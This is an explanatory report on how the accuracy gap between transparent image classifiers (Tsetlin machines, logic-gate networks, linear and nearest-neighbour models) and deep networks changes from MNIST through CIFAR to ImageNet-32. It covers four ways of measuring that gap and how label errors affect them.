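# How the accuracy gap between transparent and deep image classifiers grows from MNIST to ImageNet

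## What is a transparent image classifier, and how is its accuracy gap measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "truck". Its accuracy is the share of test images, which are not used in training, that it labels correctly. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Most of their intermediate results have no meaning that a person can state. A classifier is transparent if a person can write out and inspect its whole computation, from pixels to label. The accuracy gap is the deep network's accuracy minus the transparent classifier's on the same test images.

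The gap is small on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and wide on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, transparent classifiers get most images wrong. How fast the gap grows depends on which models count as transparent and how one measures the difference between two accuracies.

### From picture to list of numbers

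A greyscale picture is a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. An MNIST digit is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The CIFAR-10 files store each photograph's 1,024 red values first, row by row from the top, then the green values, then the blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

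Flattening a picture this way loses no information, but the list no longer shows which pixels are neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 list, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 places apart, and the red and blue values of a single pixel are 2,048 places apart. Most transparent classifiers use this list directly and treat each value as a separate quantity.

### How each model reaches a label

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each pixel by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant (score = w·x + b). It then picks the class with the highest score. *Image Classification* (Krishna, 2026) gives an example with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score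 is 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95, the sum before adding the constant), so the classifier labels the picture "dog". Because every pixel has its own weight, one can display the weights for a class as a picture, which Johnson (2022) calls the class's "template". On MNIST, the whole model consists of ten templates and ten constants, or 7,850 numbers.

Nearest neighbour has no weights; it stores the training images, measures the distance from a new image to each of them, and copies the label of the closest. The distance is usually the sum of the absolute pixel differences (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). One prediction on MNIST takes 60,000 comparisons and about 47 million subtractions, but anyone can look at the single stored image that determined the label. A common variant takes a majority vote among the few closest images.

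A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels, such as whether pixel 400 is brighter than 128. Each answer leads to another question or to a label. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 end points, while one twenty questions deep can have a million. A random forest picks the label by a vote among many trees, each grown on a different sample of the training data.

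The Tsetlin machine first turns the pixels into bits, 1 above some brightness and 0 below it. Its rules, called clauses, are lists of conditions joined by AND. Each condition, or "literal", requires one particular bit to be 1 or to be 0. *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, 2026) gives a small example, the pattern "x1 or x2", which is covered by the three clauses "not x1 and x2", "x1 and not x2", and "x1 and x2". For the input (0, 1), only the first clause holds, so the total is one vote, and the machine accepts the input if the threshold is one. With several classes, half of each class's clauses add a vote when they hold and the other half subtract one, and the class with the highest total wins (*An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, 2024). Clauses over pixels can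 be easy to read. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) prints one for the digit 1 as a small grid, with 1s down the middle, 0s to either side and asterisks wherever the pixel does not matter. The software library *torchtsetlin* (2026) writes clauses as sentences of the form "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1".

A logic-gate network also works on bits, but in layers. Each gate takes two bits from the layer below and returns one bit, following one of the 16 possible rules for two inputs, such as AND, OR or XOR (exactly one of the two). *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version in which the wiring is random and fixed, and training only chooses each gate's rule. The usual training method adjusts numbers in small steps and cannot jump from AND to OR, so during training each gate uses a weighted blend of all 16 rules. The rules are rewritten as arithmetic, so that "a AND b" becomes a·b and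 "a XOR b" becomes a + b − 2ab. After training, each gate keeps only the rule with the largest weight. The gates in the last layer are divided equally among the classes, and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most 1s. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) use a standard network with six layers of 64,000 gates, or 384,000 in total. For colour images, they compare each of the 3,072 values with three thresholds, which gives 9,216 input bits.

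A fixed-kernel machine resembles nearest neighbour, except that every training image contributes to the score. For each class the score is

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images and K, the kernel, is a similarity formula chosen in advance. Training fits only the weights α, by linear regression. The Laplace kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−L‖x − x′‖), equals 1 for two identical images and shrinks towards 0 as the L2 distance between them grows, at a speed that L sets. Radhakrishnan, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods*, trained such machines on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, which means about 1.28 billion weights. They also used neural tangent kernels, similarity formulas derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide neural networks. One of these corresponds to a network that takes the layout of the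 image into account, so a kernel machine need not treat the pixels as an unordered list.

The deep networks in this comparison are of three main kinds. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function. An MLP does not use the spatial arrangement of pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave its task unchanged. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that learns a pattern in one corner also detects it in another. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes, for each patch, how much information to use from each of the others.

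The accuracy gap depends on the deep reference network's training data as well as its design. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 CNNs on 12 datasets. In 189 of the 192 combinations, a network trained first on ImageNet and then on the new dataset beat the same network trained on the new dataset alone. If a transparent classifier is trained only on CIFAR-10 and its deep reference is trained on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, part of the gap comes from the extra data.

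### Readable and partly transparent classifiers

"Transparent" covers models that vary widely in how much of their working a person can follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three senses. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for example a proof that training will reach a unique solution. Later authors apply the third sense to prediction instead of training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts nearest neighbour as algorithmically transparent because its procedure is clear, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires the mathematical process from input to output to be fully open.

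Two grades of transparency are enough for comparing accuracies. A person can follow a readable classifier in full. Examples are one template per class, nearest neighbour, a small decision tree and a short list of clauses. This grade is close to Lipton's simulatability, though nearest neighbour fits that definition awkwardly because it requires 47 million subtractions, too many to do by hand. We still count it as readable because its rule takes one sentence to state and its evidence is one image. A partly transparent classifier, such as a fixed-kernel machine or a large forest, is exact and simple in form but too large or too layered to read in full.

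Transparency is graded for each trained model rather than each method, because the same method can produce both transparent and partly transparent models. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees for this reason. For CIFAR-10, *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) used 2,000 clauses per class, each with up to 64 literals (conditions). A reader can follow any one clause, but the label depends on the combined vote of all 20,000, which can contain up to 1.28 million literals. The trained model is therefore only partly transparent.

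Logic-gate networks are a borderline case of transparency. A trained network is discrete and exact, and a four-line table describes each gate's behaviour. But training selects hundreds of thousands of gates, the wiring is often random, and a gate in the sixth layer can depend on 64 bits scattered over the image, so it is hard to say what that gate detects. Their advocates mostly promote them for efficiency. Brändle and colleagues introduce them as a fast, energy-saving alternative to ordinary networks and cite speeds of over a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) does present them as interpretable by construction, but for tabular data, where a single input, such as a person's age, can mean much more by itself than the brightness of one pixel.

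The outer boundary of "partly transparent" is a matter of convention, because every multiplication in a CNN can also be written out. Logic-gate networks fall just inside it because their parts are so simple. Their accuracy is better evidence of what Boolean circuits can achieve than of how accurate a human-readable classifier can be.

### The datasets

Most of the comparisons were made on eight datasets. The image counts in the table include only training images, and "about" in the last column marks an average over classes of unequal size.

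| Dataset | Pixels | Colour | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
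| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet-32 | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732–1,300 |
| ImageNet | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | colour | 150,528 after cropping | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732–1,300 |

The makers of MNIST scaled and centred its digits (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in exactly the same format as MNIST, so that researchers can swap one dataset for the other (Xiao, *Fashion-MNIST*, 2017). SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. TensorFlow's catalogue lists a further 531,131 "extra" images for SVHN, so results on it should be reported with the set of images used for training.

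ImageNet's classes are much finer than CIFAR-10's, with 120 dog breeds instead of a single "dog" class, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The challenge's organisers also told annotators to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced ImageNet-32, which shrinks ImageNet's pictures but keeps every class. Tiny-ImageNet keeps 200 of the classes.

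Some of these pairs come close to controlled experiments. ImageNet-32 and ImageNet have the same pictures and classes but different resolutions. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same format but different subjects. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is less controlled because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth of the training images per class, and either difference could explain a wider gap. The subject, colour, backgrounds and image size all change at once from MNIST to CIFAR-10, which is the most quoted step.

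### Four measures of the gap

Let D be the accuracy of the deep reference classifier and T the accuracy of the transparent classifier, both as fractions, on a dataset with k classes. Suppose D is 0.99 and T is 0.95 on an invented ten-class dataset.

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points, 100 × (D − T). Here it is 4 points, so the transparent classifier makes four more mistakes per hundred images than the deep one.

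The ratio of error rates, (1 − T)/(1 − D), is the number of mistakes the transparent classifier makes for each mistake the reference makes. Here it is 0.05/0.01 = 5.

The difference in log-odds is ln(D/(1 − D)) − ln(T/(1 − T)). The odds of a correct answer are 99 to 1 for the reference and 19 to 1 for the transparent classifier, so the difference is ln 99 − ln 19, or about 1.65. This means the reference's odds are e^1.65, or about 5.2, times as high. Kornblith and colleagues use log-odds to compare accuracies across datasets of unequal difficulty because one percentage point means something different at 50% than at 99%.

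The last measure corrects for lucky guesses. With k classes of equal size, random guessing has an accuracy of 1/k, so the corrected accuracy is (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The reference has a corrected accuracy of (0.99 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.989 and the transparent classifier 0.944, a gap of 4.4 points. The correction matters most when there are few classes, because it multiplies the plain gap by k/(k − 1). This doubles the gap for two classes, but increases it by a ninth for ten and by about a thousandth for 1,000.

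Whether the gap grows with difficulty can depend on which of these measures is used. In a second invented dataset, harder but also with ten classes, D is 0.80 and T is 0.50. From the first dataset to the second, the plain gap rises from 4 points to 30 and the corrected gap from 4.4 to 33.3, but the error ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 and the log-odds difference from 1.65 to 1.39.

When the transparent classifier is already at 95%, the gap cannot exceed 5 percentage points, however good the reference is. If the reference is right on 80% of images, the error ratio cannot exceed 5, even for a transparent classifier that gets every image wrong. Log-odds have neither limit, so they are the better scale for comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) lends some support to scales of this type. It used the probit scale, which is similar to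 log-odds but converts accuracies using the bell curve. A straight line described the relationship between accuracies on an old and a new ImageNet test set better on that scale than on the plain accuracy scale.

When accuracy is near 100%, the size of the test set starts to matter. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, a number that *Cold Case* (2019) describes as a cause of concern. At 99% accuracy, random variation in which images were chosen for the test set gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The error ratio is especially sensitive to small changes in the number of mistakes at this level. If a transparent classifier makes 120 mistakes, the ratio is 6 against a reference that makes 20 and 4 against one that makes 30.

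## How large is the gap on each dataset from MNIST to ImageNet?

Tsetlin machines and logic-gate networks reach 99.35% on MNIST, 86.29% on CIFAR-10 and about 6% on ImageNet-32. A perfect deep network would therefore lead by 0.65 percentage points on MNIST, about 14 on CIFAR-10 and about 94 on ImageNet-32. The percentage-point gap to a strong deep network also grows at each step. The error ratio and the log-odds difference grow from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but not necessarily from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-32.

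### Accuracies on seven datasets

Scores from unrelated papers are hard to compare because model size, training and inputs all differ. The most useful figures come from groups that trained similar models on several datasets. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a convolutional logic-gate network, in which small circuits slide across the image like the filters of a CNN. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a flat network, which connects gates to random places in the pixel list, and for a small CNN given the same coarse inputs. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for very deep flat networks. The highest logic-gate scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate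 Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024).

The Tsetlin figures come from *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023), *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, and *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025).

In the table, a dagger marks a score that depends on engineered inputs, meaning anything other than red, green, blue or grey values compared with fixed thresholds. The last row shows 100% minus the highest transparent score in each column, which is the largest possible gap with any deep reference. This calculation excludes the score in brackets, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

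| Classifier | Source | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine, 2025 | Shende and colleagues | 98.5 | | | | | | |
| Tsetlin composite, 2023 | Granmo | | 93.0† | | 75.1† | 52.2† | | |
| Tsetlin composite, 2024 | *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* | | | | 82.8† | | | |
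| Flat logic-gate network, 2026 | An and colleagues | 98.33 | | | 59.61 | 30.60 | | |
| Flat logic-gate network, 2026 | Rüttgers and colleagues | 94.02 | 82.34 | | 57.47 | 29.5 | | 4.93; 6.15† |
| Convolutional logic-gate network, 2024 | Petersen and colleagues | 99.35 | | | 86.29† | | | |
| Convolutional logic-gate network, 2026 | Park and colleagues | 99.10 | | 77.00 | 70.28 | (62.46†) | 13.35 | |
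| Deep reference: small CNN, 2026 | Rüttgers and colleagues | 92.91 | 77.66 | | 64.01 | 39.2 | | 5.19 |
| Deep reference: vision transformer, as quoted in 2024 | *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* | | | | 99.9 | | | |
| Widest possible gap | | 0.65 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 13.7 | 47.8 | 86.7 | 93.9 |

Most of these models are only partly transparent. The logic-gate network that scores 86.29% on CIFAR-10, for example, has 61 million gates. Readable classifiers, such as one template per class, have far fewer parts and are probably even less accurate than deep networks. Fixed-kernel machines can use exact pixel values instead of bits, so we can infer little about their accuracy from these scores.

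The two ImageNet-32 scores come from the same flat design with different colour formats. The usual red, green and blue values gave 4.93% accuracy in the main comparison and 5.11% in a separate test. In that test, Rüttgers and colleagues also tried a format that stores hue, saturation and brightness separately, and accuracy rose to 6.15%. They suggest that random wiring makes it hard to combine the three colour channels, whereas the second format stores hue in a single channel.

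The table stops at 32-pixel ImageNet images partly because logic-gate networks train slowly, which makes larger images difficult to use. Brändle and colleagues chose ImageNet-32 for their tests for this reason.

### One circuit design on six datasets

Park and colleagues build their networks from small trees of two-input gates. On colour images, each tree has seven gates in three levels, so it takes eight bits from a 3 by 3 window and returns one. Each tree slides over the whole image. The network then merges each 2 by 2 block of outputs with OR, which gives 1 if any of the four is 1. It repeats this three times for MNIST, four times for 32-pixel colour images and five times for 64-pixel ones. Further layers of gates produce the votes for each class.

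They add a router, a separate circuit that uses the input to switch on one of three groups of first-level gates, so different groups can specialise in different kinds of image. One of the six datasets, Flowers-102, contains photographs of flowers in 102 categories. They shrank these photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Classes | Input bits per pixel | Accuracy without router | Accuracy with router |
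|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1 | 98.55% | 99.10% |
| SVHN | 10 | 6 | 75.58% | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93 | 68.56% | 70.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 189, plus feature detectors | 58.44% | 62.46% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 15 | 32.40% | 34.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 381 | 10.55% | 13.35% |

The router adds between 0.6 and 4.0 points of accuracy, but accuracy is 86 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on MNIST, so the choice of dataset matters far more than the router. Even with the same ten digits to classify, accuracy is 22 points lower on SVHN's photographs of house numbers than on MNIST. Part of that difference may come from the inputs, because the SVHN network compares each colour value with only two thresholds, while the CIFAR-10 network uses 31.

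A wider network does not solve the problem. When Park and colleagues added more trees to the version without a router, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off. They measured the trees' diversity by counting how often matching gates would give different outputs. This measure fell from 3.05 with 128 trees in the first layer to 1.86 with 512, so many of the extra trees nearly duplicated existing ones.

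The network with the router has an unusually high CIFAR-100 score. Its accuracy drops only 8 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, while the four other models in the main table with scores on both datasets each drop 23 to 29. Rüttgers and colleagues also trained a convolutional logic-gate network on CIFAR-100, which reached about 41%, some 21 points below the network with the router.

The inputs may explain the difference. Of the six datasets, only CIFAR-100 had fixed detectors for simple local features added to its inputs. It also had twice as many thresholds as CIFAR-10, but that is a less likely cause, since Rüttgers and colleagues found that extra thresholds did not improve their convolutional network. The router cannot be the main reason, because the version without it scores 58.44%. Park and colleagues report no CIFAR-100 run without the detectors, so the figure is too uncertain to measure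 the gap.

### Tsetlin machines on photographs

Tsetlin machines have improved quickly on CIFAR-10. *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* traces their record accuracy from 60.7% in 2020, in a master's thesis by Mathisen and Smørvik, to 75.1% in 2023. Sharma and colleagues reached 75.1% with 60,000 clauses and a training method that randomly drops clauses to reduce overfitting. Granmo matched that accuracy the same year by combining four smaller machines, and the toolbox then raised the record to 82.8% with 22 machines.

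Such a combination is called a composite. Each member turns the picture into bits in its own way and computes its usual vote total for every class. The composite divides these totals by the spread between the member's highest and lowest totals, so that all members use a similar scale. It then adds the scaled totals for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. A member with a large total for one class has more influence than a member whose totals are all small.

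This works only if a large total tends to indicate a correct answer. Granmo tested this by ranking the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images by a single machine's highest vote total. Accuracy was lowest across the full set and rose towards 100% as the set was narrowed to the images with the highest totals. The members also had different strengths. One that compared each pixel with its surroundings did best on large shapes, while one that used plain colour thresholds did best on coloured textures.

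The toolbox converts images into bits in seven ways. The simplest, the colour thermometer, compares each colour value with evenly spaced thresholds, and an adaptive version adjusts the thresholds to suit the image. Two methods compare each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and Otsu's method finds the single threshold that best separates dark from light. Canny edge detection marks the outlines. A histogram of oriented gradients (HoG) records the directions in which brightness changes within each small cell of the image.

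The next table gives the best single machine of each type on CIFAR-10, at the smallest and largest numbers of clauses.

| Input method | 2,000 clauses | 64,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour thermometer | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| Adaptive colour thermometer | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Comparison with a weighted average of neighbours | 57.9% | 70.3% |
| Comparison with a plain average of neighbours | 59.1% | 70.2% |
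| Histogram of oriented gradients | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| Otsu's threshold | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Canny edges | 50.6% | 62.4% |
| All 22 machines together | 79.5% | 82.8% |

No hand-built method beats plain colour thresholds when used alone, but the hand-built inputs help in combination because machines that use them make different mistakes. With 64,000 clauses per machine, the full composite scores 7.4 points higher than its best member. That gain is an upper limit on what the hand-built inputs contribute, because the composite also includes six plain colour machines with different window sizes and training data, and combining those may help too.

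Granmo isolates the effect of hand-built inputs more cleanly for one of the methods. Three machines without HoG scored 71.7% on CIFAR-10, and adding a HoG machine raised this to 75.1%. On CIFAR-100, adding it raised the score from 50.3% to 52.2%, although the HoG machine alone scored only 25.4%. On Fashion-MNIST the gain was 0.6 points. Hand-built inputs therefore account for a few points of the CIFAR-10 score, a small part of the rise since 2020.

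Increasing the number of clauses per machine from 2,000 to 64,000 improved the composite by 3.3 points, but the last doubling added only 0.1 points. The record composite has 22 machines of 64,000 clauses each, which makes at least 1.4 million clauses. The clauses in a HoG machine refer to edge directions, so the reader also has to understand how those are calculated.

A Tsetlin machine can stay close to a CNN on some photographic tasks, which suggests that colour photographs alone do not make the gap wide. In a more recent study, Shende and colleagues trained a Tsetlin machine on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled with facial attributes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 86.56%. ResNet50, a widely used CNN, scored 88.07%, about 1.5 points higher. The result is not in the table because F1 is not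 accuracy, and deciding whether a face has some attribute is a different task from naming an object.

### Logic-gate networks on CIFAR-10

The first trainable logic-gate networks, in 2022, were wired at random. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only 11 points, from 51.27% to 62.14%, when the number of gates grew about a hundredfold, from 48,000 to 5.12 million. The largest network took 90 hours to train on one graphics card. Petersen and colleagues attribute the limit to the random wiring, which does not let the network learn spatial relations, and replaced it with sliding trees of gates like those described above. The best of five sizes of the new design raised the record to 86.29%.

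| Model | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Inputs | Neural-network teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, medium (2022) | 0.51 million | 57.39% | plain thresholds | no |
| Flat, largest (2022) | 5.12 million | 62.14% | plain thresholds | no |
| Convolutional S (2024) | 0.40 million | 60.38% | plain thresholds | no |
| Convolutional M (2024) | 3.08 million | 71.01% | plain thresholds | no |
| Convolutional B (2024) | 16.0 million | 80.17% | edge and curvature detectors | yes |
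| Convolutional L (2024) | 28.9 million | 84.99% | edge and curvature detectors | yes |
| Convolutional G (2024) | 61.0 million | 86.29% | edge and curvature detectors | yes |

Only the three largest models received finer brightness levels, processed by fixed detectors for edges and curves. They were also the only ones to learn from a teacher, an ordinary neural network whose class scores guided their training. The finished circuit does not contain the teacher, so one can still write out every step from pixels to label. But some of its accuracy may come from what a deep network had already learned from the data.

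Petersen and colleagues changed several parts of model L, which scores 84.99%, one at a time. Accuracy fell to 81.45% without the OR step, to 80.98% with single gates in place of trees, and to 76.18% with random starting weights. Normally, each gate starts training with about 90% of its weight on the rule that passes its first input through unchanged. In these tests, they did not remove the detectors or the teacher.

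The results of Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how much those two aids contribute. Their network without a router resembles model B, with 576 trees in the first layer against 512, the same growth in width from stage to stage, and equally fine brightness levels. It has no detectors on CIFAR-10, and they mention no teacher. It scored 68.56%, 11.6 points less than model B. It is not safe to attribute the whole difference to the two aids, because the network also scored lower than the much narrower model M, which had neither, so some other detail of the training must matter too.

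Many later papers also start from smaller models. Rüttgers and colleagues used the medium designs from 2022 and 2024 to limit computation, and An and colleagues studied only flat networks. A score near 60% in these papers does not contradict the 86.29%, because it comes from a smaller or simpler network without the same help. The flat networks' scores reproduce well. With 512,000 gates, An and colleagues' randomly wired version scored 57.01%, against 57.39% for the original of the same size.

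An and colleagues also found that increasing the randomly wired network's depth from 4 layers to 80 lowered its score to 55.66%. In their alternative network, each gate takes one input from the same position in the layer below and the other directly from the image. Its score rose with depth, from 57.31% to 59.61%.

The alternative is also easier to follow than random wiring, because each output depends on a single chain of gates. In one 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates passed the chain's value on unchanged, which leaves about eleven real operations per chain. A reader could work through one chain by hand, but a layer with 128,000 gates has 128,000 chains.

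On harder datasets, the main difficulty seems to be generalizing to new images rather than fitting the training images. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network by Rüttgers and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy on the training images but only about 41% on the test images. In another of their experiments, replacing two-input gates with six-input gates in a flat network raised training accuracy from 46.1% to 73.5%, but test accuracy only from 32.5% to 33.9%.

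### The gap against a small CNN

Of the comparisons in this report, only the one by Rüttgers and colleagues uses the same flat logic-gate design and the same kind of deep reference from MNIST to ImageNet-32. The reference is a CNN with two convolutional layers that receives the same coarse inputs as the logic-gate network. The next table shows the four measures of the gap, calculated from their scores. A negative number of points, or an error ratio below 1, means that the logic-gate network did better.

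| Dataset | Percentage points | Points corrected for guessing | Error ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.84 | −0.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −4.7 | −5.2 | 0.79 | −0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The logic-gate network is more accurate than the CNN on the two greyscale datasets, although its lead on MNIST is smaller than the variation between the CNN's training runs. The CNN is more accurate on both CIFAR datasets. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points and log-odds, but slightly smaller as an error ratio, so which dataset has the larger gap depends on the measure, even for the same models.

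On ImageNet-32 the gap almost disappears, but only because both models get about 95% of the images wrong. The difference between them is again smaller than the variation between runs. A small gap is evidence of a good transparent classifier only when the CNN it is compared with also works well. Small CNNs with coarse inputs are useful for comparing designs under equal conditions, but they cannot show how far transparent classifiers are from the best available accuracy.

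### The gap against a strong reference

For CIFAR-10, *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* quotes an accuracy of 99.9% for a vision transformer with 632 million parameters. This figure is second-hand, and a small change in it would greatly affect some measures of the gap. If the accuracy were 99.5% instead, the transformer's lead over the best logic-gate network, which reaches 86.29%, would shrink only from 13.6 to 13.2 points, but the error ratio would drop from 137 to 27 and the log-odds difference from 5.07 to 3.45.

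The gap grows from MNIST to CIFAR-10 on all four measures, even with the lower figure. The best logic-gate network makes 65 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images. The error ratio on MNIST could reach 27, or the log-odds difference 3.45, only if the deep reference made at most two mistakes. The MNIST gap cannot exceed 0.65 percentage points.

Whether the gap grows from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-32 depends on how it is measured. The best transparent classifier in the table scores 6.15% on ImageNet-32. We can use this score to calculate how accurate a deep reference classifier must be on ImageNet-32 for the gap to be larger than on CIFAR-10.

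| Measure | Required accuracy if the CIFAR-10 reference scores 99.9% | Required accuracy if the CIFAR-10 reference scores 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | above 20% | above 19% |
| Points corrected for guessing | above 21% | above 21% |
| Log-odds difference | above 91% | above 67% |
| Error ratio | above 99.3% | above 96.6% |

The gap grows in percentage points if the reference labels more than about a fifth of the images correctly, with or without the correction for guessing. It grows as an error ratio only if the reference is nearly perfect on a thousand classes of tiny images. For any reference between these levels, the gap grows in points but shrinks as an error ratio. The result in log-odds is uncertain, because the reference accuracy needed for the gap to grow moves from 91% to 67% when the CIFAR-10 reference changes by less than half a point.

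The gap in percentage points shows how many more images per hundred a transparent classifier gets wrong, and it is far wider on ImageNet-32 than on CIFAR-10. The error ratio can be very high on CIFAR-10 just because the reference classifier makes so few mistakes.

### Ceilings and wrong labels

On MNIST, the deep reference model is close to 100% accurate, so almost any change in the percentage-point gap comes from the transparent classifier. On ImageNet-32, the transparent classifier is only about 6% accurate, so the gap is roughly the reference's accuracy minus 6 points. If the reference improved by ten points and the transparent classifier stayed the same, the gap would widen by ten points. CIFAR-10 lies between the two, since the transparent classifier has room to improve but the reference has very little.

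Wrong labels in the test set further lower the highest accuracy a classifier can reach, because a correct answer on a mislabeled image counts as an error. Annotators can mislabel ImageNet images because the classes are finely divided and the pictures are cluttered. A photograph can also contain objects from two classes but carry only one label, so correctly naming the other object counts as an error.

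An invented example shows how differently label errors affect the measures. Suppose the deep reference has a true accuracy of 98%, the transparent classifier has 6%, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. Both measured accuracies then fall by a twentieth, to 93.1% and 5.7%.

| Measure | Correct labels | 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Error ratio | 47 | 13.7 |
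| Log-odds difference | 6.64 | 5.41 |

Wrong labels shrink the gap in points by only a twentieth, but the error ratio by more than two thirds. They barely increase the transparent classifier's errors, because it already misclassified most of those images, but they more than triple the reference classifier's. If the error ratio falls between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, poorer labels may therefore be part of the reason.

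Labelling mistakes are not always random. If annotators regularly confuse two breeds of dog, the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, and a deep network can learn to repeat them. Its measured accuracy would then be higher than its true accuracy, and the ceiling would be higher than in the example.

The same effect appears on MNIST at a smaller scale. Suppose the reference makes 20 apparent mistakes and the transparent classifier makes 65, an error ratio of 3.25. If both models correctly classify 10 test digits that have wrong labels, the true counts are 10 and 55, and the ratio is 5.5. The gap is 0.45 percentage points either way.

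## Why do simple models do so well on centred digits?

MNIST's makers removed most of the variation in position, size and background from the images, so a given pixel covers roughly the same part of the digit in every image. Classifiers that treat pixels as separate quantities depend on this. Nearest neighbour labels about 97% of MNIST's digits correctly, but in one experiment its accuracy was only 14% on digits that had been moved and distorted.

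### From NIST forms to MNIST images

MNIST's digits come from handwriting that the US standards agency NIST gathered on forms. NIST's original training set came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set from 500 high-school students, whose digits are harder to recognise. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups so that their own training and test sets would be alike.

*Cold Case* reconstructs how MNIST's makers processed NIST's images, which were grids of 128 by 128 pure black or white pixels, each with one digit. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which turned pixels along the digit's edges grey. They then placed the digit's centre of mass, the average position of its ink, at the middle of a 28 by 28 image.

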